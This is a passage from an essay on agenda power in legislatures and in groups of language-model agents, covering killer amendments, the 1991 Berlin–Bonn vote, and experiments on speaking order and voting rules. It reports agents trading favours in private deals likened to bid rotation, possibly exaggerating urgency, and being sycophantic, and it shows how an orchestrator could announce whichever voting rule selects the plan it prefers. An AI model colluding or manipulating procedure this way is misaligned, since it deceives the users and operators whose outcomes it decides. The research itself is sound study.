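The main difficulty is that we don't know whether the southern Democrats who voted against both Powell's amendment and the amended bill wanted the original bill. If most of them didn't, passing no bill may have been the Condorcet winner all along, in which case Powell's amendment didn't change the outcome.

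The votes of Republicans who supported the amendment and then opposed the amended bill are also hard to interpret. A Republican who wanted no bill at all, but preferred the original to the amended version, could have voted for the amendment only to defeat the bill. If enough Republicans did this, the original bill was the Condorcet winner and strategic voting defeated it. The same roll calls are therefore consistent with a cycle, with a bill that would have failed even without the amendment, and with a Condorcet winner that lost to strategic voting.

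The House also had more than three options. After adopting Powell's amendment, it voted 262 to 158 against replacing the bill with the Eisenhower administration's own programme (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 123*).

Better evidence on the southern Democrats came from party archives. Party leaders take *whip counts*, private tallies of how members say they will vote. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins 2006) reports that C. Lawrence Evans and colleagues found such a count for the school bill. Enough southern Democrats had told their leaders that they supported the original bill, or leaned toward it, for it to pass easily. This supports Riker on the point his critics had most doubted. The count is weaker evidence than a vote, since members risk little by making a promise to a party leader, and it can't show whether the Republicans were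 sincere. Evans has since published data from more than 650 whip counts in *Whip Counts*, so researchers can check other cases in the same way.

Logs from a team of AI agents that uses the amendment procedure would have the same gap, but a developer who still has the agents can fill it by asking them the missing question.

### A search through fifty years of bills

Riker and Mackie argued from famous cases. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched more systematically for what scholars of Congress call *killer amendments*, which cause a bill to fail that would otherwise have passed. Under majority rule, this requires the cycle that Riker described: the bill beats the status quo, the amended bill beats the bill, and the status quo beats the amended bill.

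Between 1953 and 2004, the House defeated 134 bills and resolutions in a recorded final vote. It had amended 26 of them by an earlier recorded vote, so these were the only candidates. Finocchiaro and Jenkins checked whether the two votes had divided the House differently, using scores that place each member on two dimensions according to their voting record. If both votes split the members along the same line, the amendment had probably made the bill stronger or weaker without bringing in a second issue.

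Only the Powell amendment clearly passed every test. Seven other bills were possible cases, and the rest were unlikely. After looking more closely at the politics of those seven, Finocchiaro and Jenkins concluded that four of them also fitted the pattern, making five in 52 years.

Their tests could count too many cycles or too few. A legislature can divide differently on two votes without a cycle, so some of the five may not be real cycles. The search would also miss any bill that leaders never brought to a vote because they feared such an amendment. For most bills, there was also no direct evidence that the unamended version would have passed.

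Scholars had previously identified five likely killer amendments, including Powell's, and all of them concerned race, which suggests that the tactic's success depends on the issue. Finocchiaro and Jenkins explain that legislators can usually defeat a killer amendment by voting against it strategically. Doing so becomes dangerous when voters care strongly about the issue and understand it at once, because legislators then have to explain a vote that looks like a betrayal. AI agents may have no constituents, but an agent instructed never to vote against a certain principle would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

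The small number of cases may be weak evidence that cycles are rare, because Levmore, in *Public Choice Defended*, thinks Congress is a poor place to look for them. Parties limit the options, and members vote yes or no on one question at a time, so a cycle can exist without appearing in the record. Members can also usually ask to vote on the parts of a proposal separately. Levmore expects cycles to be most common in informal groups, such as a family or a class choosing an exam format, and least common in Congress. He therefore accepts, for the sake of argument, that Mackie may have refuted every example, but denies that this refutes the theory.

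That is fair to the theory, but it also supports much of Mackie's argument. If rules and parties nearly always keep cycles from affecting the outcome, Riker was wrong about how often agenda setters exploit cycles in legislatures, even if he was right about what could happen without those rules.

### Why legislatures are so stable

The McKelvey–Schofield theorem suggests that a legislature deciding several issues could keep overturning its own decisions, yet real legislatures rarely do. The economist Gordon Tullock asked why in a 1981 article, *Why So Much Stability?*, and answered that legislators trade votes.

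Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast gave a different answer the same year, building on Shepsle's 1979 work. They pointed to how legislatures divide their labor. Each committee may propose laws only on subjects within its *jurisdiction*, and amendment rules keep members from attaching unrelated matters to a bill. Such rules can produce what Shepsle and Weingast called a *structure-induced equilibrium*, a result that the rules make stable even though the members' preferences alone would not.

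Suppose three legislators must set spending on schools and roads. In billions of dollars, the first would ideally spend 1 on schools and 5 on roads, the second 3 and 1, and the third 6 and 4. Each prefers budgets that are closer to its ideal. The distances for three possible budgets are:

| Schools, roads | First legislator | Second legislator | Third legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
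| 4, 3 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2, 2 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

These budgets form a cycle. The second and third legislators prefer (4, 3) to (3, 4). The first and second prefer (2, 2) to (4, 3). The first and third prefer (3, 4) to (2, 2).

Now suppose a bill may change only one of the two amounts. The budget of 3 for schools and 4 for roads becomes stable, because each amount is the middle of the three legislators' ideals. Only the third legislator would gain from raising schools to 4, and only the second would gain from cutting roads to 3. A bill that made both changes would win, but the rule doesn't allow one.

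If each software agent in a team is allowed to edit only its own component, the team has a similar structure and may be more stable for the same reason.

The jurisdictions and amendment rules that remove the cycle also give power to whoever controls each subject. If the third legislator controls a schools committee that can refuse to send bills to the floor, and current spending is 5 on schools and 4 on roads, nothing will change. The other two would cut schools to 3, which the third likes less than 5, so the committee never sends them a bill.

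Riker had already questioned this line of argument in 1980, noting that rules are themselves the result of decisions, so members who lose under a rule will try to change it. In the example, the second and third legislators both gain if they suspend the one-subject rule and pass the budget 4, 3, so the cycle among budgets would become a cycle among rules.

The extent of this depends on how far ahead members look. Once the rule is gone, the first legislator can propose 2, 2, which the second will support. That leaves the third legislator worse off than at the start, so it has a reason to keep the rule even though it would like to break it once. Many legislatures also make their rules hard to change, and members who expect to cast hundreds of votes can't easily tell which rule will favour them. This may explain why rules outlast particular majorities, but it doesn't prove that rules are safe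 from the same conflict.

### Berlin or Bonn?

After reunification, Berlin was Germany's capital again, but parliament and government were still in Bonn. Bode writes in *Die Hauptstadtfrage* that in April 1991, before the vote on the seat of government, the heads of the constitutional bodies and the leaders of the parliamentary groups agreed on a procedure for it. The economist Wolfgang Leininger published an analysis of the vote in 1993.

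On 20 June 1991, the Bundestag, the German parliament, considered several motions on where parliament and government should sit. The Bonn motion, listed first in the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 12/34* (1991), would keep both in Bonn and share out other functions. The Berlin motion would move parliament to Berlin and have the government plan the transfer. A compromise would put parliament in Berlin and keep the government in Bonn.

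The Bundestag voted on the compromise first and rejected it by 489 to 147, with 18 abstentions, according to the German monthly Blätter. In the final vote, Berlin beat Bonn by 338 to 320. *Abstimmung über den Parlaments- und Regierungssitz, 20. Juni 1991* (2011), from the federal agency for civic education (bpb), shows that the large parties were divided. The Christian Democrats (without their Bavarian sister party) favoured Berlin by 146 to 124, and the Social Democrats favoured Bonn by 126 to 110. Members from western states preferred Bonn by 291 to 214, but those from the new eastern states preferred Berlin by 124 to 29.

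The compromise lost heavily, but it might still have beaten Berlin in a two-way vote. Members who wanted Bonn had good reason to reject the compromise while Bonn was still available. If Berlin had been the only alternative, they might have preferred the compromise because it kept at least the government in Bonn.

To see how much could depend on this, suppose that the 147 supporters of the compromise all ranked it first and all took part in the final vote. Suppose also that everyone who voted for Bonn or Berlin in that final vote would rather have had the compromise than the other city. If at least 83 of the 147 turned to Berlin in the final vote, three procedures would have given three different results:

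| Procedure | Winner | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The votes as held | Berlin | It beat Bonn by 338 to 320 after the compromise failed |
| One vote each for a favourite | Bonn | It had at least 256 first choices, and Berlin at most 255 |
| Successive two-way votes | The compromise | It would have beaten either city |

The compromise is a Condorcet winner, so there is no cycle here. As in the earlier example of the successive procedure, it loses only because it comes up first.

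However, these rankings are an assumption. Many members may have thought that a parliament couldn't work hundreds of kilometres from its government. If enough of Bonn's supporters ranked the compromise last, Berlin was the Condorcet winner and the order of the votes made no difference. The vote totals are consistent with both possibilities, so they can't establish that the procedure decided the outcome, but they do show why both sides had reason to care about it. A 1994 law kept several ministries in Bonn, so Germany ended up with something closer to the compromise than the votes suggest.

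### Agenda power without a cycle

The best field evidence of agenda power comes from settings where that power does not depend on a cycle. Oregon's school districts were a natural test of Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it model. A district that wanted to spend more than a legally fixed amount needed its voters' approval. If they refused, spending fell back to that amount, which in some districts was too little to keep the schools open.

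Romer and Rosenthal studied Oregon school budgets from the 1970s and found, as their model predicts, that districts whose schools would have had to close if voters rejected the budget tended to spend more than the model of a decisive median voter could explain. The data are observational, and districts with a very low fallback may have differed in other ways. Officials could also hold another vote after a defeat, which made their first offer less final than the model assumes. Still, the finding is evidence from real budgets that a bad default helps the proposer, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone's preferences were circular.

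In the US House, agenda power is mostly the power to keep bills off the floor. Cox and McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* that majority party leaders block bills that most of their own members oppose, and so avoid votes that would divide the party. Their main evidence is that the majority party is seldom *rolled*, meaning that a bill passes although most of the party's members vote against it. The minority party is rolled far more often.

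A *roll* in October 2013 shows what such blocking can prevent. During a federal government shutdown, House Republican leaders blocked a vote on reopening the government without major concessions on health policy. When they later allowed a vote on a deal to end the shutdown, it passed 285 to 144, with only Republicans voting against it.

Low roll rates alone don't prove that leaders control the agenda. The majority party usually contains the median member of the House, or someone close to the median, so bills that suit the median member often suit most of the party too. Votes are also a biased sample, because leaders help decide which votes take place. In a rival account, *floor theory*, power belongs to all the members voting on the floor. Ramjug (2024) was still testing the two accounts against each other in a doctoral dissertation, so the question remains open.

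Control over amendments is easier to observe. Finocchiaro and Jenkins describe how reforms in the early 1970s made it easier to demand recorded votes on amendments, and the number of these votes rose sharply to a peak in 1977–78. From the 1980s, majority leaders increasingly used special rules to restrict which amendments members could offer. Such rules can exclude killer amendments, so these may be rare in the record partly because agenda setters used their power to protect bills from cycles.

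An orchestrator that decides which proposals reach a vote can likewise keep a default that most agents would replace, even if their preferences are consistent.

The Norwegian political scientist Bjørn Erik Rasch compared voting procedures in European parliaments and found that most use the successive procedure, under which the order of voting matters even when there is a Condorcet winner. According to Bredereck and colleagues, he also found that members of Norway's parliament, which uses this procedure, very rarely gained by voting against their true preferences.

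Norwegian legislators seldom distort a result by voting strategically, but they also seldom use strategic voting to defend themselves against a badly chosen voting order. Custom may protect them instead. Bredereck and colleagues mention several things that can fix the order in a parliament, including the speaker, the government, the date of each proposal and a convention of voting on the most extreme proposal first. That convention leaves the speaker little room to steer the result. If the proposals lie on one line and members have single-peaked preferences, voting on the extremes first always leads sincere voters to the Condorcet winner, because an extreme proposal can pass only if more than half of the members like it best of those remaining, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

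## Does the order of speaking and proposing sway groups of AI agents?

Voting on the most extreme proposals first protects a parliament whose members already know what they want. But groups of language-model agents usually talk before they decide, and what they hear can change how they rank the options. Their speaking order can therefore affect the result even if nobody has chosen the order of the votes.

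Speaking order changes the agents' preferences, while voting order affects which option wins when those preferences are fixed. For example, the three agents with the goals of accuracy, speed and brevity have rankings of GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 that form a cycle. The speed agent ranks Qwen1.5 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4 last. If the accuracy agent speaks first and persuades the speed agent to swap its last two choices, GPT-4 beats both other models. This removes the cycle, and under the amendment procedure a setter no longer gains anything by reordering the votes. If the brevity agent speaks first and the speed agent doesn't make the swap, the setter can still get any of the three models adopted.

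### When speaking first helps

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one stronger model and two copies of a weaker model in each debate. The three agents answered multiple-choice questions, speaking in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The stronger model spoke either first or last. The experiment covered 798 questions and ten pairings of models.

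Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the stronger and weaker models had given different answers when working alone and the group then adopted one of those two answers. The group chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Groups were also slightly more accurate when the stronger model spoke first (68.8% against 66.4%). The stronger model lost less influence by speaking last when it was much better than the weaker ones.

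Part of this may be because the stronger model is outnumbered. When it speaks last, it faces two copies of the same model that have probably already agreed with each other, whereas when it speaks first, it can answer before meeting any opposition. The experiment never put the stronger model in the middle, so it can't fully separate the effect of speaking late from that of facing a majority.

In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) gave two agents opposite positions on questions such as whether to ban gambling, and told each to convince the other. They ran up to 1,000 debates for each of three models at each level of rudeness they tested. The agent that opened the debate won 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and the side it argued. It had an advantage on both sides, so the choice of topics can't explain the result.

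Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest two causes. One is *anchoring*, in which the first argument becomes a reference point and later arguments don't move the listener far enough from it. The other is *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to, and the agent that speaks second has the first chance to give in.

Early votes can sway a group, as early arguments can. In Tian and colleagues' experiment with four agents and a restart rule, the answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when the agents couldn't see one another's votes and 67.8% of the time when they could see the votes so far. The first figure is a baseline, since a good answer should attract both early and late votes even without any influence. When votes were visible, some agents explicitly cited the majority as a reason for joining it.

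Hashemi, Ji and colleagues studied the same effect on a much larger scale in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents could also see how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents. The experiment included 16 such groups of 720 agents for each of 13 models. Half of these groups saw the songs listed by popularity, and the other half saw them in random order.

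The songs' popularity varied much more between these groups than chance would produce. To measure the early agents' influence, Hashemi and colleagues tested whether a song's later popularity was better predicted by the first 30 agents' choices or by its popularity among agents who saw no counts. The first 30 agents' choices were the better predictor for all 13 models when the songs were listed by popularity, and for 12 when the order was random. More capable models were less likely to follow other agents' choices. When songs were listed by popularity, GPT-5's choices differed from independent judgement about as much as people's did in an earlier experiment with music downloads.

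### When speaking later helps

Kikuta (2026), in *AI Tour Meeting*, had three agents plan a trip by taking turns in a fixed order. An agent could ask the others questions, search for information or propose an itinerary for the other two to vote on. An accepted itinerary replaced the current one, and the meeting ended when all three agents said in succession that they were satisfied. Kikuta set up 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict and ran each meeting three times so that every participant took every place in the speaking order.

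When the agents wanted similar things, their place in the speaking order made no significant difference. When their preferences conflicted, even partly, the groups accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than proposals from the first.

This is surprising in one respect, because the alternative to the opening proposal is having no itinerary, and a bad default should help the proposer, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. But that model allows only one proposal. The travelling agents could expect others, so they lost little by turning down the first one.

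Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, also found that later speakers had more influence. Five agents, each representing a simulated person, discussed how to divide a budget among four priorities for AI policy. After each round, a separate "policy writer" agent drafted a budget, and its last draft became the final budget. The researchers measured each agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched what the person it represented had wanted, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match.

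The main experiment included 5,947 of these discussions with models from several developers. In a repeat with 6,000 discussions among Google's Gemini models, the average match rose from 73.9 points for the agent that spoke first in each round to 75.7 for the one that spoke fifth.

People's wishes matched their own group's budget only 6.2 points better than they matched the budgets of groups in which they had no agent. The gain from speaking fifth instead of first was more than a quarter as large as this gain from being represented.

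### Why the results differ

Whether a question has a right answer does not by itself explain when speaking first helps and when speaking later does. Speaking first helped on the multiple-choice questions, which had right answers, but it also helped in the two-sided debates, which were about matters of opinion. Speaking later helped with the travel plans and budgets, which had no right answers either.

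A better explanation may be that agents had to do different things to succeed. In the debates, an agent had to get others to abandon their answer for its own, because two multiple-choice answers allow no compromise and Xu and colleagues measured influence only where one side's original answer won. In the travel meetings and budget discussions, an agent could succeed by finding a plan that suited others as well as itself. This is easier once the agent has heard what the others want and, in the travel meetings, seen how they voted.

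Two details of the travel meetings support this explanation. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others for input, while later speakers often succeeded without asking. Order also made no difference when the agents wanted similar things, because there was little to learn. Researchers could test the explanation by showing every agent the others' preferences before the meeting. If the later speakers' advantage disappeared, information was probably the cause.

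Another possible explanation for the budget discussions is reading order, because the policy writer reads the last speaker's message just before drafting the budget, and models sometimes give more weight to what they read last. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), agents answered reasoning questions independently, read everyone's answers in a set order and then revised their own. Placing the correct answers last raised accuracy by more than 20 points for some small models, and by 3 to 4 points for GPT-4o-mini. All the agents had answered before they read anything, so the gain came from reading order alone.

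But models don't always favour what they read last. *Herd Behavior* (2025) found that agents generally conformed more when they read about peers who disagreed with them before peers who agreed. As described earlier, single AI judges also show position bias, so the direction of the effect probably has to be measured for each system.

The rule for when a choice becomes final also matters. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI assistants buying services for customers could compare several offers, but they chose the first one between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. At 100%, an assistant never waited for a second offer, so the first seller won through speed rather than persuasion. In the travel meetings, an early proposal had no such advantage because the group could replace an accepted plan until everyone was satisfied.

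Speaking order may also affect privacy. Agents in *CalBench* (2026) negotiate meeting times while trying to keep their calendars private. Speaking first made no significant difference to the cost of an agent's schedule and mainly affected privacy.

### Long-winded and stubborn agents

The way an agent talks can matter more than when it talks. In the budget experiment, Anthis and colleagues also varied the instructions that the represented person gave to the agent. The effects among the Gemini models were as follows:

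| Change | Better match with the person's wishes (points) |
|---|---|
| Writing about 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Being very uncooperative instead of very cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating the preferred budget in numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 |
| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

The first two figures are calculated from the average effects of ten extra words and of one step on a ten-point scale of cooperativeness. Exaggerating the numbers didn't help more than stating them accurately, and arguing more logically made no difference. People who know these tricks could therefore gain influence without better reasons, at least until everyone else uses them too.

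Stubbornness also increased an agent's influence in the multiple-choice debates. When the stronger model spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 percentage points, nearly half of what it had lost by not speaking first, and made the groups 1.6 points more accurate. Telling the weaker models to be less agreeable increased their influence too, but made the groups 2.4 points less accurate.

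When Xu and colleagues told some agents in these debates to be more outgoing, those agents wrote longer messages but did not consistently gain influence. Longer messages may help more when a writer turns the discussion into a budget than when the agents settle on an answer themselves.

If every agent is stubborn, the group may not decide at all. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents in a network tried to agree on a colour. The more often agents chose a different colour from most of their neighbours, the less likely the game was to end in consensus (correlation −0.44). Part of this correlation is true by definition, since agents that differ from their neighbours haven't yet agreed. When a group fails to agree, the default or the tie-break rule determines the outcome, so an agent that likes the default has good reason to be stubborn.

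Whoever sets the rules also has more power when agents are stubborn. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) examines transcripts of agents deliberating about policy and concludes that when individual attitudes hardly change, the group's structure and its way of combining opinions decide the outcome. In one group with a leader, the outcome matched the leader's earlier position.

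### Do the agents really change their minds?

The effect of speaking first can fade during a debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debate American political questions in all six possible speaking orders. Another model scored each statement on a seven-point scale of agreement. Speaking order significantly changed the agents' average attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence. Early in the debate, all three agents leaned further right if the Republican had spoken first, and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing statements, after ten rounds, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

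A group that votes after the opening statements could therefore reach a different result from one that votes after ten rounds. But a longer discussion won't always remove the effect. In the multiple-choice debates, the first speaker still had an advantage after four rounds, when agreement among the agents had largely stopped growing.

The political agents may have behaved differently because each had a political identity to return to. The model's own leanings may also have influenced their final positions. In a related test, announcing the final round moved the Republican agents towards the Democrats' position.

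Agents that change their answers to match a majority may still retain some of the information behind their original answers. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied agents that gave in to a majority on questions that take two steps to answer. Their internal states still contained the intermediate fact that leads to the right answer, although this doesn't prove that they still believed it. Giving in also depended on whether an agent could see its earlier answer. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. It is unclear whether agents that give in would return to their original answers in a secret ballot.

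A group can even settle on something its members initially disfavour, without anyone arguing for it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which agents meet in pairs and each picks one of two words. Both gain points if they pick the same word and lose points if they don't. The agents remember their last five meetings. They earn the same points whichever word they agree on, but many lean towards one word when they first choose.

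Flint and colleagues measured how four models respond to every possible memory, then used these responses to simulate groups of different sizes. Some groups amplified their members' initial leaning, others reversed it, and some developed a strong leaning although their members had started out almost neutral. When choosing between "straight" and "gay", individual Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

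A reversal is possible because an agent's first choice doesn't determine how it responds to experience. Suppose agents tend to start with X, but abandon X after one failed match and abandon Y only after several. Two agents may both pick X on the first try and keep choosing it. A larger group will have more failed matches before everyone agrees, and those failures move the agents towards Y.

Larger groups are also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

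These agents had no goal except to match one another, so agents with goals of their own may be harder to move. Still, asking each agent separately what it prefers may not reveal the majority relation after they interact. A setter who plans an agenda from those answers could be relying on outdated rankings.

### Testing voting order by itself

None of these experiments isolates the effect of voting order. In the travel experiment, the agents held formal votes but also wrote their own itineraries, so a different speaking order could lead to different options. In the song experiment, every agent had the same songs to choose from, but seeing earlier recommendations changed which ones they chose. In Fuad Ali's bargaining experiment, the agents had fixed payoffs but voted only once. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' benchmark uses fixed, randomly drawn rankings but has no agenda. None of these studies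 varies the agenda for AI agents whose rankings are known to form a cycle, although such an experiment may exist elsewhere.

The theorem is proven, but we don't know whether AI agents would stick to their rankings from one vote to the next, or whether they would look ahead to later votes.

To find out, researchers could give three agents the rankings of the accuracy, speed and brevity agents. They would replace the model names with neutral labels, since a language model may have its own opinion of GPT-4. The agents would vote by secret ballot under the amendment procedure, without discussion. Control groups would have the same rankings, except that the speed agent's last two choices would be swapped to remove the cycle. In the groups with a cycle, sincere agents should adopt the option held back to the last vote, and strategic agents should adopt the option that beats it. In the control groups,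 the option standing for GPT-4 should win on every agenda.

If the winner in the control groups changed with the agenda, the agents would be voting inconsistently, and a similar change in the other groups would be weak evidence of agenda power. Researchers would vary which option comes first in the prompt to guard against position bias. They would also ask each agent to compare every pair of options before and after the voting, to check whether its ranking changed. Half of the groups would see the whole agenda and the other half only the current pair, which would show whether agents look ahead when they can.

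With 100 groups for each combination of agenda, rankings and information, this would take 1,200 elections and 7,200 ballots. The song experiment was much larger, with 168,480 agents. A more realistic version would give the agents goals instead of rankings and let them form their own preferences, though researchers would then have to check which groups had a cycle.

Researchers could then add a discussion before the vote, vary who speaks first, and privately collect the agents' rankings again afterward, before voting starts. They could measure the effect of speaking order by comparing these rankings across speaking orders. To measure the effect of voting order, they could compare the winners under different agendas among groups that ended the discussion with the same rankings. The same data would show whether discussion usually removes cycles, as it did when the speed agent swapped two choices,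 or creates new ones.

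## Who holds power when AI agents or their coordinator choose the procedure?

The experiment proposed above fixes the amendment procedure in advance. In a working system somebody has to choose the procedure, and that choice is agenda power one level up. Suppose nine agents rank three plans as follows:

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
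| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

Three common voting rules then produce three different winners:

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Borda (2 points for first place, 1 for second) | B 10, A 9, C 8 | B |
| Instant runoff | B drops out, then C beats A by 5 to 4 | C |

An orchestrator that has already collected the rankings can work out all three results and then announce the rule that selects the plan it prefers. It doesn't need to change the list of plans or any agent's ballot.

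Letting the agents vote on the rule doesn't solve the problem if they know one another's rankings, because they can then predict which plan each rule will select. Plurality selects A, Borda selects B, and instant runoff selects C. Plurality beats Borda by five votes to four, because five agents prefer A to B. Borda beats instant runoff by six to three, because six prefer B to C. Instant runoff beats plurality by five to four, because five prefer C to A. The rules form the same cycle as the plans, so whoever orders the votes on the rules can get any of the three plans adopted. Disputes over rules in parliaments can have the same cause.

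### Same ratings, different recommendations

Language models already make this kind of choice when people ask them to recommend something for a group. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options and asked for one joint recommendation. The audit compared the models' answers with two established rules. One picks the option with the highest total rating. The other, *least misery*, looks at the lower of each option's two ratings and picks the option for which it is highest. In one case the ratings were:

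| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total, 10, but the first person would dislike it. D is the least-misery choice because both people give it a 4. When the users let the models choose the method, GPT and Qwen recommended C, and Claude recommended D.

The two rules can conflict only if one person prefers C and the other prefers D. If neither preferred D, D couldn't win under least misery, and if neither preferred C, C couldn't have the higher total. So when the rules conflict, a vote between C and D would tie, and the model's choice of rule breaks the tie.

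Du tested 600 such conflicts with random ratings and another 600 with real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The models could apply both rules. When told which one to use, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials. When they had to choose a method themselves, they recommended the option with the highest total in the following shares of cases:

| | Random ratings, method not mentioned | Random ratings, model told to choose | Film ratings, method not mentioned | Film ratings, model told to choose |
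|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 79% | 56% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 53% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59% | 81% | 61% | 86% |

Nearly all the other recommendations were for the least-misery option. Telling the models to choose moved Claude and Qwen towards the option with the highest total. GPT moved away from that option on random ratings and showed no reliable change on film ratings. The prompt also asked for a short explanation, so either instruction could have caused the shifts.

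A developer who replaces one of these models with another could therefore change which user gets their way, even with the same ratings and prompt. Repeating an identical prompt also changed the recommendation in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. Someone who can rerun the request and keep the answer they like has a little of an agenda setter's power, and can defend either answer as fair.

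Users may never learn that there was a choice of method. When the prompt didn't mention the method, the models immediately recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of the conflicts. But when users said they wanted to decide how to weigh their preferences, the models recommended an option only once in 3,600 responses. They almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to pick.

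Du's cases involve two people and one exchange, so they can't contain a majority cycle. They show that choosing the rule can matter without such a cycle.

### Rules that agents make for themselves

Agents that meet repeatedly can also develop their own rules. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents shared one machine. Each had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, usually within 25 minutes. An agent could run commands only during a reserved window of up to five minutes, and waiting in the queue counted toward its time limit.

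An agent requested a window by stating the position it wanted in the queue, how long it needed and how many of its 1,000 credits it would pay. The agents gave reasons for their requests and could message one another privately. Each then cast a ballot ranking all the candidates, including itself, and a scheduler turned the ballots into a queue. The agents had instructions to rank mainly by price but no formula, so they had to settle ties between equal bids themselves.

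In one case, an agent proposed ranking tied agents by ascending task number because everyone could apply that rule without coordinating. Another agent later cited it as "the board's established tie-break". The first agent had called the rule neutral, but any fixed order favours someone, and this one gives every tie to the agent with the lowest task number.

A group of Kimi-K3 agents developed a longer list of tie-breaks: shorter window first, then tighter deadline, then seniority. In one round, two agents each bid 1,000 credits, and one offered the other first place on grounds of seniority. The other declined because window and deadline, which ranked above seniority, both favoured the agent making the offer. It said that a tie-break cited only by the agent it benefits is "self-preference with a rationale attached".

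Three rounds later, there was another tie at 1,000 credits, and this time the criteria conflicted. One agent wanted 120 seconds and the other wanted 150, but the second had less time left before its deadline. The first cited the agreed list, which put duration ahead of deadline. The second argued that the group had agreed to the list when both criteria favored the same agent, and that the two agents would have more usable time in total if it went first. The first replied that its rival had won an earlier tie on duration. Each agent was defending the rule that put it first, much as the nine agents above would.

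Another weakness of the deadline tie-break is that it relied on information agents weren't supposed to share, because Kumar and colleagues had told them to keep their remaining time private. Other agents couldn't check this information, so an agent could gain by exaggerating its urgency.

Agents sometimes set aside the price rule as well. In one GLM-5.2 group, the highest bidder offered 300 credits but gave up first place to an agent that had bid 250 and had less than a second to spare. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the mechanism an operator specifies may not be the one that allocates the resource.

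### Private deals and shared memory

Two agents can also settle a tie by private agreement. In one round, a GLM-5.3 agent gave up first place in return for the other agent's promise of support at the next tie. They tied again in the next round, and the other agent kept its promise. Kumar and colleagues compare standing arrangements like this to *bid rotation*, in which rival bidders collude by taking turns to win.

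The table gives the share of rounds in which AI judges found each behaviour during the agents' first task:

| | Making rules | Trading favours | Forming coalitions | Excluding others from a coalition's favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19% | 19% | 14% | 2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5% | 18% | 27% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5% | 21% | 16% | 6% |

Four older or smaller models (Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) formed no coalitions and rarely did any of these things.

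When GLM-5.3 agents couldn't remember earlier rounds, the share of rounds with coalitions fell from 27% to zero, and the share with traded favours from 18% to zero. This makes sense, because agents have no reason to rely on a promise about the next tie if everyone will have forgotten it.

The researchers' software also helped the agents' rules persist. The researchers had a language model condense the record of older rounds and told it to preserve promises about future rounds and any rule the group had settled on for resolving ties. The agents invented the rules, but the designers made the agents more likely to treat them as precedent in later rounds. A developer who told the summariser to drop some or all of the tie-break rules could change which rules the group followed without joining any negotiation.

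No single agent seems to have taken control of the queue. In runs of three models where agents couldn't revise their bids, the most successful agent came first in 25% to 28% of rounds, compared with the 20% each of the five would have had in an equal split. Deals became less common late in a run, as agents competed by bidding more. GLM-5.3's median winning bid rose from 350 credits in the first quarter of a run to 625 in the last.

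The percentages depend on how three AI judges classified the negotiations, and one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the models studied. Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether the agents' rules helped or harmed the group. The tasks were so hard that no agent completed its first one, and the researchers haven't yet compared the agents' arrangements with a central scheduler. It is therefore unclear whether an operator should discourage these rules or adopt the better ones.

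### Does an equal right to propose give agents equal power?

Unlike the coding agents, which made rules as a side effect of their work, the agents in *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) had lawmaking as their task. Each agent read a dilemma about AI governance, proposed a law, argued for it and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. They did this five times for each dilemma. They could not change the voting procedure, so the experiment is about proposal power and does not show what agents would do if they controlled the procedure.

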